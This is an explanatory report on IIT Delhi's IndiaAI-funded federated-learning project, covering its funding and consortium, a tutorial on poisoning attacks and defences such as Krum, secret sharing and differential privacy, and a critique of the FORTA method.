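# IIT Delhi's IndiaAI project on robust privacy-preserving machine learning

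## What was commissioned, from whom, and what the government has reported since

In October 2024, the Indian government selected "Robust Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Models" for funding. The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi leads the research project, with two other universities and a government standards body as partners. The project is on federated learning, in which many participants, known as clients, train one shared model while each keeps its own data and sends out only model updates. *Federated Learning*, a page from partner university IIIT Delhi, describes how a central server combines the updates into a new version of the model. Hospitals, for example, could train a diagnostic model this way without pooling their patients' records.

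In the project's title, "privacy-preserving" means that nobody can work out a participant's data from what the participant sends or from the finished model, and "robust" means that training still produces a good model when some participants send faulty or malicious updates. Meeting both requirements at once is harder than meeting either alone. *Leveraging Analog Codes for Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Jagadeesh, 2026), the abstract of a seminar talk by an IIT Delhi engineer, calls the combination "a fundamental challenge" wherever participants cannot trust one another. The abstract does not mention the government's project.

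### The IndiaAI Mission and its smallest pillar

On 7 March 2024, India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore over five years (about ₹103.7 billion; a crore is ten million). IndiaAI, a division of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), runs the Mission through seven pillars. The allocations below come from MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament.

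| Part of the Mission | What it pays for | ₹ crore over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | A shared pool of 10,000 or more graphics processors | 4,563.36 |
| Innovation Centre | Large models trained on Indian data | 1,971.37 |
| Startup Financing | Support for AI start-ups | 1,942.50 |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships, courses and data labs | 882.94 |
| Application Development | AI applications for public problems | 689.05 |
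| Datasets Platform | Public-sector data made ready for AI | 199.55 |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Responsible-AI tools, checklists and guidelines | 20.46 |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 |

The IIT Delhi project belongs to the IndiaAI Mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar, which receives about 0.2% of the Mission's budget, a fifth of the amount reserved for overheads and contingency. IndiaAI says the pillar is meant to provide a balanced, India-specific approach to governing AI, with tools and standards developed in India. Outside institutions that compete for grants do much of that development.

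### The call for proposals

MeitY opened the competition, its *Call for Expression of Interest on Responsible AI*, on 22 December 2023 under an earlier scheme, the National Program on Artificial Intelligence. The call closed on 4 February 2024, a month before the cabinet approved the Mission. By the time the winners were known, the government was presenting the call as the first round of the Mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar.

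MeitY offered grants on ten themes, including "Privacy Enhancing Strategies", under which it listed data minimisation, anonymisation, differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what is released, usually met by adding noise) and privacy-preserving machine learning. The purpose was to lower the risk of re-identification, unauthorised access and data leakage while organisations kept using the data. The ministry mentioned neither federated learning nor malicious participants in the theme's description, so the applicants appear to have added the robustness half of the project themselves.

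The grant terms limited projects to two years. A university's chief investigator had to be a regular faculty member with experience in responsible AI. The university had to supply its own laboratory, since MeitY would not pay for workstations, servers or laptops. MeitY encouraged joint applications and wanted evidence that the partners had worked together successfully before. Grantees could not transfer the work or the money to another institution, and they needed IndiaAI's approval before collaborating with a foreign party on the project or taking other funding for it.

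Evaluators were to ask whether a proposal defined clear, measurable milestones and gave quantitative and qualitative measures of its impact. The winning proposal presumably contained some. Readers could use them to judge the result, and would learn far more about the commission from them than from the single sentence the government has released.

The ministry chose eight projects from more than 2,000 proposals, according to News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission Selects Eight Responsible AI Projects* (2024), a report from the state broadcaster dated 17 October. A committee drawn from several kinds of organisation advised on the evaluation. The other seven projects cover machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data), synthetic data, bias mitigation, explainable AI, ethical certification, algorithm auditing and governance testing.

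A second round opened in December 2024 and drew more than 400 proposals. The Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) lists the round's five winners: three projects on detecting deepfakes, one on gender bias in language models for agriculture, and one on security testing of generative AI. IIT Delhi's project is the only one of the thirteen in the two rounds that falls under a privacy theme.

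### The consortium

The most detailed official description of the project is one row of a table that the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, published in January 2025 as an annexure to a release about India's AI plans. The row gives the theme as "Privacy Enhancing Strategy" and names four applicants: IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC). IIT Delhi is listed first. This report calls it the lead because NDTV, in a syndicated story on the October 2024 selection, described it as working "in partnership with" the other three.

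IIT Delhi and IIT Dharwad both belong to the national network of public engineering institutes. Dharwad, in the southern state of Karnataka, is one of the younger members. Despite the similar abbreviation, IIIT Delhi (Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology) is a separate university specialising in computing and electronics.

TEC, the technical standards body of the Department of Telecommunications, stands out among the partners. It is involved in three of the eight projects, including this one. The other two are with IIIT Delhi, on tools for assessing the fairness of AI models, and with Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a private university, on governance tests for large language models. The annexure sets out a three-step certification process for the fairness project, so a standards body has an obvious role there. For the privacy project, it gives no division of labour. TEC might turn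 the results into a standard or bring a telecom use for them, but both are guesses.

### The stated aim

According to the annexure, the project is to develop robust algorithms for distributed or federated learning "which perform well in an adversarial environment susceptible to attacks". This is the whole official aim. Although the theme and title both refer to privacy, the aim describes robustness and includes no privacy guarantee. It does not mention differential privacy or encryption, or specify what information should be hidden from whom.

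Federated learning keeps data on the client, and the drafters may well have regarded that as the privacy measure. It is a weak guarantee, because the updates that clients send can themselves reveal private data. "Attacks" could be read broadly enough to include a server that tries to extract such data, but "perform well" refers to the quality of a model, which can be high even if the algorithm leaks private data.

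The omission may mean little, though. The same annexure lists a project on "Explainable and Privacy Preserving AI for Security", by the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology in Pune and the company Mindgraph Technology, and its description also leaves out privacy, mentioning only accuracy and interpretability. Whoever shortened each proposal to one line seems to have left the word out both times. The full proposal from IIT Delhi and its partners may define privacy carefully.

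The aim is equally vague about robustness. It does not specify what share of malicious clients the algorithms must withstand or how much accuracy they may lose in doing so. It also does not name a field of use, whereas the bias project at the National Institute of Technology Raipur is specifically for medical systems. Almost any competent paper on attack-resistant federated learning would meet the stated aim, so it is a poor standard for judging the finished work.

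### The money

The relevant budget for this project is the pillar's ₹20.46 crore, not the Mission's total outlay. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, a March 2026 report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives the same figure for the pillar. The pillar includes the thirteen projects, guidelines and checklists, and the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025. If the ministry spent the entire allocation on the thirteen projects, the average grant would be just under ₹1.6 crore (about 16 million rupees), which in this case would be spread over up to four partners. That is the highest possible average, and this project's grant could be above or below it. The public record does not give the project's actual grant, start date, agreed duration or principal investigators.

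Spending was also slow at first across the whole Mission. The 2024-25 financial year ended less than six months after the eight projects were selected. For that year, the government budgeted ₹551.75 crore for the Mission, cut that to ₹173 crore, and spent ₹19.24 crore, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026). For 2025-26 it budgeted ₹2,000 crore, cut that to ₹800 crore, and had spent ₹256.86 crore by the end of December 2025. MeitY told the committee that the first phase had gone into setting up institutions, consulting and writing operational guidelines. These sums cover every pillar of the Mission, including graphics processors, so they don't show when IIT Delhi was paid, but they make a late start plausible.

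In the same evidence, MeitY said it generally pays grants in instalments, and that a review and steering committee checks a project's progress and spending before recommending the next payment. If the ministry follows this practice for the responsible-AI projects, it has regular assessments of the IIT Delhi work.

### Progress as the government tells it

The government has mostly repeated publicly that the project was selected. In its Rajya Sabha answer of 20 December 2024, MeitY gave only the theme, applicants and title, which was reasonable two months after the announcement.

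Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), released on 30 January, went slightly further and presented the eight projects as simultaneous efforts on data privacy and algorithm auditing. It named tools under development for two of them, Nishpaksh for IIIT Delhi and TEC's fairness project and Parakh for Civic Data Labs' auditing project, but none for the privacy project. This is weak evidence that those two projects were ahead, because the list was carelessly made (Mindgraph Technology appears as "Minecraft Technologies") and research on algorithms need not produce a named tool.

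In July 2025 the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the Lok Sabha, the lower house, that the government was funding research at the IITs on deepfake detection, privacy enhancement and cybersecurity, according to an agency report carried by LatestLY, *India to Host AI Impact Summit in February 2026*. This description fits the IIT Delhi project, but it would also fit other grants.

Parliament has asked about results more directly. During its inquiry into AI, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology asked MeitY what progress it had made on projects "like machine unlearning", synthetic data, bias mitigation in healthcare and algorithm auditing. The ministry began its reply with the call for proposals, the 2,000 responses and the eight selections, followed by a table of themes, titles and organisations. The committee's examples did not include privacy, and the reply may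 be much older than the March 2026 report containing it, since the hearings started in January 2025. Even so, the question gave the ministry an obvious chance to mention a prototype or a publication, and it chose to start with the selection process.

The original call limited projects to two years. If a project began as soon as the government announced it, it would have reached that limit in October 2026.

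## How to train a shared model when clients may attack and the server may pry

### One round of federated training

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. An update lists the change a client proposes to each parameter. In each round of training, the server sends out the current model, collects the clients' updates and combines them into one, a step called aggregation. It then applies the combined update to the model and starts the next round.

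Most systems aggregate by averaging, with more weight for clients that hold more data. If client i holds nᵢ of the system's n records and sends the update uᵢ, the model w becomes

w + Σ (nᵢ / n) × uᵢ

Suppose a hospital with 300 records proposes raising a parameter by 1.0, and another with 100 records proposes 2.0. The server raises it by 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 2.0 = 1.25. Real updates hold thousands or millions of such numbers, but the examples below use one number and clients of equal size.

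### How updates leak and how they poison

Clients compute their updates from their records, so anyone who sees an update can sometimes work backwards to the data. For example, a model might predict a risk score by multiplying a patient's age by a weight and adding a constant. If a client trains it on one patient, the gradient (which determines how training adjusts the model) for the constant is proportional to the prediction error, and the gradient for the weight is that same number times the patient's age. Someone who sees 0.5 for the constant and 31 for the weight can divide 31 by 0.5 and learn that the patient is 62.

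Larger networks rarely allow such a shortcut, so attackers use gradient inversion. They start with made-up inputs and labels, compute the gradient these would produce, and adjust them until the gradient matches the one the client sent. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) traces the technique from single samples to large batches and text.

Researchers dispute how well gradient inversion works in practice. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that reconstructing images is improbable in modern vision systems, even when a client trains on one image at a time. That result assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives. The result is somewhat reassuring for hospitals that train on scans, but less so for those that train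 a small model on tables of patient records.

A client may also be Byzantine, meaning that it may send anything, through malice or malfunction. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data poisoning, where a client trains on corrupted data, from model poisoning, where it writes a harmful update directly. An attacker may want to ruin the model or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour they can trigger later.

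Averaging has no defence against this. Suppose five honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.02. A single attacker who guesses that these add up to 5.1 can send −11.1, which makes the average of the six −1 and moves the model in the wrong direction. Two attackers who each send 10, without guessing the sum, raise the average of the seven updates to about 3.59.

### Krum: pick the update with the closest neighbours

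A server that sees every update can look for the ones that agree. Krum, an aggregation rule from 2017, does this with distances. Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire (2023), in *ByzSecAgg*, define it for N clients of which at most A are Byzantine. Each update gets a score, the sum of its squared distances to the N − A − 2 updates nearest to it:

s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², taken over the N − A − 2 nearest uⱼ

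Krum uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With the five honest updates and the two 10s, N is 7 and A is 2, so each score covers three neighbours.

| Update | Three nearest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.29 |
| **0.9** | 1.0, 0.7, 1.1 | **0.09** |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 10 (each of the two) | 10, 1.4, 1.1 | about 153 |

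Krum picks 0.9, close to the honest average. The two malicious updates are identical, so the distance between them is zero, but each one's score also includes its distances to two honest updates. Krum requires N > 2A + 2, which makes every score cover more than A neighbours. At most A − 1 of a malicious update's neighbours can also be malicious, so its score always includes honest ones.

Gentler rules include Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates, and the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean sorts the values of each parameter, drops the A highest and A lowest, and averages the rest, which gives 1.17 here.

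Attackers who know the rule can send updates close to the honest ones. If the two attackers send 1.3 instead of 10, each scores 0.05, which is lower than the best honest score of 0.09, so Krum picks the malicious value. The shift from 1.02 to 1.3 is small, but the attackers can repeat it in every round.

Krum also works poorly when honest clients hold very different data. A children's hospital may send honest updates that are far from everyone else's, and Krum will ignore them, as it ignores the honest 1.4 above. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) acknowledges that a distance test has difficulty telling unusual data from an attack.

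Even when clients have similar data, Krum guarantees only that the update it chooses will point, on average, in roughly the right direction, and only if honest updates scatter little around the true gradient. With 40 clients, 12 of them attackers, Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues' formula requires the typical scatter to be below about 4% of the gradient's length. Gradients usually shrink near the end of training, so this condition becomes harder to meet.

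### Hiding the updates: secret sharing, secure aggregation and differential privacy

Secret sharing splits a value into pieces so that only a large enough group of holders can recover it. In Shamir's version, the client hides the value in a polynomial. To share the number 5 among three holders, it picks a random slope, say 3, and gives them the values of 5 + 3x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two holders can draw the line and read off 5 at x = 0. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can have any starting value. (Real protocols work modulo a large prime number, which makes this strictly true.)

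Shares can also be added. A second client hides the number 2 in 2 + 4x and hands out 6, 10 and 14. Each holder adds its two shares and sends the sum, 14, 21 or 28, to the server. These sums lie on the line 7 + 7x, so the server learns that the total is 7 without seeing the 5 or the 2. This is secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server learn the combined update without seeing individual ones.

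A common version uses masks to reduce traffic. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number that one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel in the sum. If a client drops out halfway, its masks no longer cancel. So and colleagues explain that clients therefore secret-share the short keys that generate the masks, and the server collects enough shares to remove the leftover masks.

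A correct sum can still leak. A server that knows one of the two clients sent 2 can subtract it from 7. The finished model may also give away details of its training data. Differential privacy limits both kinds of leak. It compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's data, and requires that for every set Q of possible outputs

P(output from D is in Q) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D′ is in Q) + δ

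With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most about 10%. With ε = 10, it can change that probability by a factor of up to about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee. To meet the limit, a system usually caps the size of each contribution and adds random noise.

The privacy guarantee depends on what it protects and who adds the noise. It can protect a single record or all of a client's data. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues argue for protecting all of a client's data in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026), because records from a specialised hospital resemble one another and noise fitted to one record may not hide the pattern they share. A trusted server can add noise once, to the combined update. If clients don't trust the server, each must add noise before sending its update,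 and the total noise is usually much larger.

### Measuring distances between hidden updates

The two repairs conflict because Krum has to compare individual updates and secure aggregation hides them, so the server can't pick a malicious 10 out of the sum. A system could in principle run the whole robust rule on encrypted data, but Lesaignoux and colleagues explain that this takes a lot of computation. Sorting and comparing normally take different steps for different inputs, and those steps would reveal the data, so the encrypted version must always do the worst-case amount of work. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) says it is still unclear whether robust rules are compatible with existing secure aggregation, which is built mainly for sums.

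So and colleagues' system, BREA, avoids most of that work because Krum needs only distances. In the earlier example with shares of 5 and 2, the first holder has 8 and 6, the second 11 and 10, and the third 14 and 14. Each holder subtracts one share from the other and squares the difference, which gives 4, 1 and 0. Those three values lie on a parabola that equals 9 at x = 0, which is (5 − 2)², the squared distance between the hidden updates.

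BREA does this for whole updates in five steps:

1. Each client rounds its update to whole numbers.
2. It sends a share to every other client, along with cryptographic commitments that expose invalid shares.
3. Each client computes squared distances between the shares it holds and sends the results to the server.
4. The server reconstructs the true distances, using an error-correcting code to repair false answers, and runs multi-Krum.
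5. The clients add up their shares of the selected updates, and the server recovers the total.

The server never sees an individual update, but it learns the total, which clients it selected, and the distance between every pair of updates. With 40 clients, that is 780 distances a round. These distances reveal which clients have similar updates and whose update differs most from the rest, which could be sensitive for a hospital. The privacy proof also assumes that the server and clients don't collude. A server colluding with one client would have that client's update and its distance from every other update.

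So and colleagues tested BREA with 40 clients, 12 of them Byzantine. The trained model classified handwritten digits about as accurately as one trained by plain averaging with no attackers, while plain averaging under attack failed to converge. Results were similar with 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, that each held only two kinds of digit. But the attackers sent random numbers, which are easy to spot, rather than updates close to the honest ones. The 40-client test could also tolerate at most one client dropping out under BREA's conditions, given that it selected 13 updates and protected against seven colluding clients.

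The bigger practical obstacle is traffic, since every client sends every other client a share as long as the full update. ByzSecAgg cuts each update into K pieces and packs them into one polynomial, which makes each share K times shorter. Packing breaks the distance calculation, so clients share the pieces a second time in reverse order. If two updates differ by a in the first piece and b in the second, then

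(a + bx)(b + ax) = ab + (a² + b²)x + abx²

and the middle coefficient is the squared distance. Clients add random terms to hide the other coefficients.

Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues consider 1,000 clients and an image model with 21.8 million parameters. By their formulas, a BREA client sends about 21.8 billion numbers per round, while a ByzSecAgg client can send about 220 million, which is still ten times the size of the update. The server learns the same distances in both schemes.

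### Where the trade-off stands

Recent work has improved each side of the problem, usually by giving up something on another. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) addresses clients with very different data. Its protocol works entirely on shares. It first replaces each update with a mixture of its nearest neighbours, which makes honest updates more alike, and then applies Krum or multi-Krum.

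They tested the aggregation rules on handwritten digits with 40 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, and a very uneven data split. The table gives the best test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs of standard training.

| Attack | Krum | Krum with mixing | Multi-Krum | Multi-Krum with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts that stay near honest updates | 74.0 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 86.9 |
| Updates built to oppose the honest direction | 23.5 | 52.2 | 45.5 | 60.0 |
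| Honest updates with the sign reversed | 45.5 | 61.5 | 52.8 | 61.1 |
| Training on wrong labels | 62.1 | 89.7 | 87.1 | 89.3 |

The plain multi-Krum column represents BREA and ByzSecAgg. Mixing improves accuracy in every row, though two of the attacks still hold it to about 60% on an easy task. However, mixing makes traffic per client grow with the square of the number of clients, while the main term in BREA's traffic grows linearly. The server also learns the distances between the mixtures, in addition to those between the original updates.

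In *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), the server learns only the sum of the updates, so it cannot compare them. Instead, each client proves cryptographically that its update is within a size limit. This prevents catastrophic damage, but attackers can still do steady harm by sending any value inside the limit. With a limit of 1.5 in the running example, two attackers could move the average of the seven updates anywhere between 0.30 and 1.16.

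In return, the distances stay hidden from the server, and aggregation takes three rounds of messages. An earlier system with similar protection needs 9 to 13 rounds for 1,000 clients. Ma and colleagues' experiments assume that at most 5% of clients are corrupt, compared with 30% in So and colleagues' test.

Differential privacy worsens the conflict because its noise makes malicious updates harder to tell from honest ones. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), on banking and healthcare, measures this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model finds rare cases without false alarms. Plain averaging scored 0.72 without an attack and 0.03 under attack. A trimmed mean raised the score under attack to 0.39, but adding privacy noise cut it to 0.12. The trimmed mean's advantage narrowed once ε fell below about 10, and even ε = 10 is a very weak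 privacy guarantee.

Xiang and colleagues prove that some of this loss is unavoidable, even with a trusted server. In the worst case, the error of any method is at least proportional to

(A / N) G² + (1 + A / N) × d G² log(1/δ) / (ε² (N − A)²)

where G measures how much honest clients' data differ and d is the number of parameters. The first term is the price of robustness. The second is the price of privacy, which attackers raise slightly. Recruiting ten times as many clients, with the same share of attackers, divides the second term by 100 and leaves the first unchanged. A large phone network could therefore afford strong privacy more easily than a dozen hospitals could.

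Clients that add their own noise because they don't trust the server face a harder trade-off. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) found one exception in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, which studies the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. A little noise widens the gap because it makes the robust rule less stable. Enough noise narrows it again because attackers can no longer tell whose data the honest clients hold. But a model with a small gap can still perform poorly on both kinds of data, and heavy noise still makes training less accurate.

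### What a test has to report

The project aims to develop algorithms that perform well under attack. A useful test of them would start by specifying the number of attackers, their share of all clients and what they do. At a minimum, the attackers should send random vectors. The test should also include attacks that send updates only slightly different from honest ones, and at least one attack designed against the specific defence.

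The data split matters as much, because a rule that works when every client holds similar data may fail when each client holds data from only two classes. Evaluating a defence takes four accuracy figures, with and without the defence, both under attack and with no attack. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, B and V P, 2026) reports only the two under attack, 0.84 with the defence and 0.41 without it.

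One of the five clients in their test was an attacker that misreported its training loss, a measure of its error. Plain averaging doesn't use reported losses, so the false reports alone can't explain the drop to 0.41. A run without the attacker would have helped identify the cause.

Accuracy can also be a poor measure when the cases that matter are rare. In the banking and healthcare study, the system with both protections had slightly lower accuracy under attack than undefended averaging (0.65 versus 0.68), but its F1 score was about four times as high.

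The report on a privacy test should list what the server, the other clients and any colluding group learn, including distances and the names of selected clients. If the method uses differential privacy, the report should also give ε and δ for the whole training run, the unit of protection and who adds the noise. Bhaskar and colleagues call their method privacy-preserving, but their server receives every client's update.

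Evaluations should measure computation, network traffic and rounds of messages at the number of clients the system is meant to serve. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), training still worked with up to 70 simulated clients, but protecting against malicious participants took more computation and communication than protecting against merely curious ones.

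## A method from IIT Delhi and other research by the partners

In July 2025, nine months after the government selected the project, two researchers at IIT Delhi posted a method that fits the project's stated aim. Shahul and Harshan (2025), in *FORTA*, combine Krum with secret sharing so that a server can reject malicious updates. They say the server can do this without seeing anyone's update. They acknowledge no funder, and no public source connects FORTA with the IndiaAI project. Harshan, who also goes by the name Harshan Jagadeesh, presented FORTA in the March 2026 seminar talk as achieving both privacy and robustness. A small test gives some support to the robustness claim, but the privacy claim fails because the server can work out every client's update.

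### Secret sharing with real numbers

FORTA follows the outline of BREA, a system by So and colleagues, but changes the arithmetic. BREA works with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so results wrap around like the hours on a clock. If the prime is too small, the wrapping can hide an attack. Modulo 97, a squared distance of 100 becomes 3, so an update at distance 10 looks closer than one at distance 2, whose squared distance is 4. A larger prime prevents this but slows the calculation, and rounding loses some accuracy whatever the size of the prime. Shahul and Harshan avoid both problems by using real and complex numbers.

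A client hides its update w in a polynomial

P(x) = w + r₁x + r₂x² + … + r_T x^T

where T is the number of colluding clients the system must withstand and the coefficients r are random draws from a bell curve. Each of the N clients receives the value of P at a different Nth root of unity. These roots are the N complex numbers that give 1 when raised to the Nth power, and they lie evenly spaced around a circle. Because of that spacing, the random terms cancel when someone averages all N shares, which leaves w.

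With four clients, the roots are 1, i, −1 and −i, where i is the square root of −1. Suppose T is 1, one client hides 5 in 5 + 3x, and another hides 2 in 2 + 4x.

| Holder | x | Share of 5 | Share of 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | i | 5 + 3i | 2 + 4i | 3 − i |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 4 | −i | 5 − 3i | 2 − 4i | 3 + i |

Each holder sends the server its difference. The four differences average 3, which is 5 − 2.

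The server can also check the differences it receives. If everyone is honest, the differences from holders 1 and 3 have the same total as those from holders 2 and 4, here 6. If holder 3 sends 8 instead of 4, the totals are 10 and 6, and a second check of the same kind shows that holder 3 sent the false value. This method is an error-correcting code, in which the server receives more values than it needs and uses the extra ones to find and correct false ones.

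Using real numbers instead of modular arithmetic makes the secrecy slightly weaker. In modular arithmetic, a share is equally likely to take any value, whatever the secret. With real numbers, the random coefficients are drawn from a bell curve and are usually close to zero, so each share reveals a little about the update. Larger coefficients reduce this leakage but increase rounding errors. Shahul and Harshan do not say how large the coefficients were in their tests or calculate how much the shares leak.

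### Attackers who hide in rounding errors

Computers store real numbers with limited precision, so the server's checks never balance exactly, even when all clients are honest. Attackers can therefore falsify their differences by amounts that look like rounding errors, which distorts the distances Krum relies on. To counter this, Shahul and Harshan have the server decode a separate set of values for every parameter and every pair of clients, then count how often each client is flagged across all of these. Rounding errors should cause only scattered false alarms, while a persistent attacker should be flagged repeatedly. Shahul and Harshan leave the details of this step to a longer journal version.

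The server turns the counts into suspicion weights, λ, that add up to 1 across all clients. It then adjusts each client's Krum score:

new score = λ × Krum score + (1 − λ) × s

where s is the lowest Krum score divided by N − A − 2, the number of neighbours in each score. Suppose s is 0.1 and two clients have Krum scores of 2 and 3. If the client with the 2 has a weight of 0.10 and the other a weight of 0.02, their new scores are 0.29 and about 0.16. The server now prefers the client whose update is further from the rest, because it looks less guilty.

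The server selects the clients with the lowest new scores and, as in BREA, recovers the sum of their updates from the shares.

Shahul and Harshan prove that the adjusted rule has a better guarantee than ordinary Krum under a condition that, with some algebra, reduces to honest clients' suspicion weights already being well below the attackers'. If all weights are equal, the proof gives no improvement. The server has nothing to count against an attacker that poisons its own update but handles everyone's shares correctly, so the adjusted rule has no proven advantage against such an attacker.

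Attackers may also be able to frame honest clients. FORTA as published has no equivalent of BREA's commitments against invalid shares, so a malicious client could send a false share of its own update to one honest client. The honest client would unknowingly use that share, and its differences would look falsified in every pair that includes the attacker. A server might notice that the errors occur only in those pairs, but under the published rule it counts only how often each client is flagged.

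### The test with 30 clients

Shahul and Harshan tested FORTA on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories), which they split evenly among 30 clients. Ten of the clients were Byzantine attackers that added noise to their updates or rescaled them, and also corrupted shares to distort the distances. The system was set to withstand nine colluding clients, and the server selected eight updates per round.

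Plain averaging did badly, ordinary Krum did better, and the adjusted rule did best on both collections. The results are given only as curves of accuracy over training, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. There is also no run without attackers to show how much the defence itself reduces accuracy. Because the data were split evenly, the experiments did not test the case where Krum is weakest, when honest clients have very different data. The attackers poisoned updates and corrupted shares in the same runs, so it is unclear whether the adjustment helps against poisoning alone.

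The test had ten attackers, the most the code is guaranteed to handle. With T = 9, each polynomial has ten unknown coefficients. The server receives 30 values, so 20 are surplus. Correcting an error takes two surplus values, in effect one to find it and one to repair it, so the code is certain to correct ten errors. If one honest client dropped out, it would be certain to correct only nine. Krum's own condition, N > 2A + 2, would have allowed 13 attackers.

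These settings also let the attackers break the secrecy between clients. When T is 9, any ten shares are enough to reconstruct an update, and the ten attackers hold ten shares of every honest client's update. If they all pooled their shares, they could recover every update, apart from rounding error. Shahul and Harshan treat poisoning and collusion as separate threats with separate limits, but attackers who cooperate on one could easily cooperate on the other. A 31st client would have prevented this, since the system could then have withstood ten colluding clients and still corrected ten errors.

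Shahul and Harshan argue that modular arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, but they did not compare FORTA with BREA on speed or accuracy. FORTA probably sends far more data than BREA. Thirty clients form 435 pairs, and for every pair, each client sends the server a difference as long as the full update. For a model with a million parameters, that is 435 million complex numbers per client per round. A BREA client sends the server one number per pair. Most of the data FORTA sends is redundant, because the 29 differences between any one client and the others determine all the rest. Shahul and Harshan list reducing communication and computation as future work.

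### The server can work out every update

FORTA's server can calculate every update, because it recovers both the full difference between every pair of updates, which it uses for Krum, and the sum of the selected updates, which it needs to change the model. This contradicts Shahul and Harshan's claim that the honest-but-curious server in their threat model adds up the selected updates without knowing the individual ones. The paper does not discuss this problem and nobody seems to have published it, but a few lines of algebra are enough to check it.

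Suppose the server selects three clients with updates of 1, 2 and 6. It learns that the sum is 9 and that the first update differs from the other two by −1 and −5. Adding those differences to the sum gives 9 − 1 − 5 = 3, which is three times the first update, so the first update is 1. For m selected clients, the rule is

wᵢ = (sum of the selected updates + sum of (wᵢ − wⱼ) over the other selected clients) / m

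The same calculation works for every parameter, so the server recovers the whole update. It can also recover the rejected updates, because it has their differences from the selected ones. If the first client's value is 1 and a rejected client's value is 19 higher, the rejected value is 20. In the 30-client test, the server could have recovered all 30 updates in every round, with errors no larger than the rounding noise. It could then have tried gradient inversion on each one.

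BREA does not have this flaw, because its server learns only the distances between updates. A distance gives the size of the difference between two updates but not its direction, and updates with a million parameters can differ in a million directions. Knowing the sum as well does not determine the directions.

FORTA still hides updates from other clients, as long as at most T of them collude. But if clients trusted the server with their updates, they could send them directly over an encrypted connection, and the server could run Krum without secret sharing.

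One possible fix is for clients to square and sum the differences before sending them, as in BREA. The server would then recover only distances, and traffic would fall sharply. But squaring doubles the degree of the polynomial, which leaves fewer surplus values for correcting errors. With 30 clients and T = 9, the code could correct five errors instead of ten, and correcting ten would take 39 clients. FORTA therefore gets some of its tolerance of attackers by revealing more to the server.

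Shahul and Harshan wrote the paper for the IEEE Information Theory Workshop 2025 in Sydney, and conference papers are short. The promised journal version could change the protocol or add a step that hides the differences, but it does not appear to be public yet. The abstract of the 2026 talk repeats the privacy claim without explaining how the system would prevent this calculation.

### Training over a noisy radio channel

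Ranjitha Prasad of IIIT Delhi and B. N. Bharath of IIT Dharwad, the two other universities in the consortium, have co-written a federated learning paper on a different problem. *Channel-Adaptive Robust Aggregation for Over-the-Air Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Networks* (Fatima, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CHARGE-FL. "Robust" in the title refers to radio noise, fading signals and slow clients, and the method has no defence against malicious clients.

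In over-the-air federated learning, clients send their updates at the same time on the same radio channel. The signals add up in the air, so the server receives their sum instead of collecting each update separately. Noise distorts the sum, and slow clients, known as stragglers, delay the round. An earlier method, COTAF, waits for a fixed number of training steps and leaves out the stragglers.

CHARGE-FL can end a round early, for example when the channel is good or an application needs a new model. It groups clients by the number of training steps they have finished, averages the updates within each group, and then averages the groups. Clients also scale their signals to the size of the updates in their group, so that noise does not obscure small updates from slow clients.

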